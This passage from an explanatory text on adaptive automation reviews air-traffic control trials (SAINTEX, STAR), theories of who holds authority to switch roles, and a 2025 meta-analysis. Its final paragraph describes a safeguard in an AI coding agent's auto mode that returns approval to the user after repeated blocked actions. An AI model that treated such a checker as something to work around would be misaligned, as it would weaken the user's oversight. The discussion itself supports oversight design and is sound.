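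- With SAINTEX and automatic allocation. When the computer estimated that the demands on the controller had passed a limit, it gave SAINTEX the suitable conflict with the nearest deadline. The controller could not change the allocation.

SAINTEX was a servant in the second condition and an agent in the third, although it resolved conflicts in the same way in both.

Eight of the nine controllers rated their workload highest without SAINTEX. Of those eight, four reported less workload when they allocated the conflicts themselves and four when the computer did. The controllers also performed better with SAINTEX, and automatic allocation was safest, with the fewest near misses per conflict. But the controllers disliked automatic allocation because they could not intervene when SAINTEX's solution was not the best one.

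Controllers who allocated the conflicts themselves had the extra work of predicting conflicts and deciding who should handle them, which is largely the planning controller's job. Under the automatic method, a controller who had taken on an easy conflict could not pass it to SAINTEX when a difficult one arrived.

The trial had only nine controllers and no reported significance tests, so the difference in safety between the two methods is suggestive at best. It also shows only what happened under overload. Controllers in the next trial said that SAINTEX would be useless at the traffic levels of the time, because handing over conflicts would leave them with too little to do.

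That second trial put the planning controller in charge of allocation. Three pairs of controllers handled about 60 aircraft an hour. In one version, the planning controller divided the conflicts between the radar controller and SAINTEX. In another, a program called PLAF divided them by predicting when the radar controller would be overloaded, and the planning controller could overrule it.

All the radar controllers wanted their planning colleague to make the allocation, because the colleague had the information earlier and perhaps had more time. They left about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX but kept checking its work, and complained that it wasted fuel and ignored weather and military zones. These findings come from questionnaires, so they are better evidence of what controllers would accept than of how well the arrangement worked.

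Later trials tested STAR, the program that works out a solution from a strategy the controllers choose. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) ran them with three pairs of controllers and twice the usual number of aircraft, as reported in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*. In one condition, STAR was off and the controllers had only a shared display of the conflicts. In another, the planning controller chose the strategy and the radar controller decided whether to delegate the solution. In the last, the radar controller did both.

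Controllers reported a significantly higher workload when the radar controller had to do both jobs than when STAR was off. When the planning controller chose the strategy, workload did not differ significantly from that in either of the other conditions. Aircraft tended to use 1% to 2% less fuel with STAR off, because STAR kept them at least 12 nautical miles apart although the standard was six.

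The controllers delegated 63% of the problems for which they had entered a strategy or a delayed instruction, but they delegated only about a quarter of those completely. They often let STAR turn an aircraft away from a conflict, then put it back on course themselves before STAR would have. Debernard and colleagues take this as a sign that the controllers were monitoring the conflicts properly. It also suggests that delegating half a task can be useful.

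Debernard and colleagues treat the controllers' success with doubled traffic as evidence for the system. But the controllers also managed that traffic with STAR switched off, so the shared display may have helped as much as STAR did. There were also too few controllers for firm statistical conclusions. The best-supported lesson from the series is that deciding who does a task is itself work, and a busy operator may need someone else to make that decision.

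### Who may change the roles

Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes the authority to reallocate tasks from the level of automation. SAINTEX shows why this distinction is useful, because a reader could know what it did to the aircraft without knowing whether the controller or the computer had decided that it should.

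The usual principle is that a person should have the final say, and there are practical reasons for it. The software that switches roles can fail, and watching for bad switches gives the operator another task. But an operator who needs help may be too busy to ask for it. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed that a person with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

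Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether the operator or the computer should decide when to automate a task. In one from 1991, participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to automate a tracking task. In another, from 1994, leaving the decision to the computer seemed more helpful when the workload could change suddenly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. Operators may therefore become poor judges of when to delegate by the end of a shift, even if they were good ones at the start.

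Inagaki has also studied the question mathematically, using the case of an engine failure during take-off. If the engine fails before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, the pilot should abandon the take-off; otherwise, the pilot should continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has a second or two to recognise the alert, judge the situation, decide and start braking if necessary. The alert may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate.

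Like Sheridan and Parasuraman's formula, Inagaki's model compares expected losses, but it also accounts for how little time remains. The pilot should decide if the aircraft is far below V1 when the alert sounds, and the computer should decide if the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances. Under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority, and it may have to pass from one to the other within seconds.

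The message "engine failure" calls for opposite actions before and after V1, so Inagaki considered replacing it with "Go" or "Abort". In an experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer. The commands would also have the weakness Sarter and Schroeder found, because a pilot cannot easily check the diagnosis behind "Abort".

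Even with a model, the best arrangement depends on what the designer wants to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, comparing levels 5, 6 and 7 of the ten levels of automation. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, gave the lowest workload. The operators were simulated too, so the results depend on how well the software represented people.

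The reactor operator could set the rule in advance. On a quiet shift, they might decide that the computer will propose extra cooling and wait for approval, but may open the valve unasked if nobody responds within an agreed time. The computer would then switch roles itself, under a rule the operator had chosen and could cancel. The agreed time has to meet the same limits as any other veto window.

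### Adaptive systems in 2025 and 2026

Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis gives the most recent overall figures for adaptive automation. It pools 35 studies and expresses each benefit as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. The average benefit was about 0.50 for workload, 0.40 for trust, 0.35 for task performance and 0.30 for safety and failure handling.

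These pooled figures are weaker evidence about changing roles than they seem, because they combine studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation and studies that compared it with manual work. A benefit over manual work may come from having automation at all, so a designer choosing between a fixed role and a changing one needs separate results from the first group. The paper also gives only approximate effects and does not list the 35 studies, which makes the results hard to check.

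In a 2004 experiment it discusses, Kaber and Endsley tried to separate the effects by varying both the level of automation and whether the automation came and went during a control task. By Johnson's account, the level mostly determined how much work people completed on the main task. The adaptive periods helped with a secondary monitoring task, probably because they gave people time to look at it. For the reactor, this would mean choosing the right role for the valve first, then considering whether temporary help would free the operator to watch the next unit.

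Johnson found the largest benefits when a change in the operator's state, such as rising workload, triggered the automation. Events such as faults came next, and poor performance was the weakest and least consistent trigger. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, automation that stepped in when people performed badly sometimes increased their fatigue and anxiety. Under high stress, people who controlled the changes in automation themselves worked more actively and felt more confident. An operator who has just made a mistake may be about to correct it, and could see the computer's intervention as a reprimand.

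The hope that changing roles will keep operators in practice, by giving them regular turns at manual control, is still largely untested. None of the studies measured skill retention over the long term. Only two tested people on the manual task afterwards, and the results of one suggested a slight decline in skill.

Claude Code's auto mode changes roles in everyday use. The program works as an agent until its checker has blocked several actions, then goes back to asking for approval, however busy the user is. This is a sensible precaution, because repeated blocks suggest that the agent has met something unusual. But the user then has to judge a difficult request when they may not have been watching, much like the plant operators whom the IAEA did not want to use as spares. A short account of which actions were blocked and why would give the user something to check before approving the next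 one.
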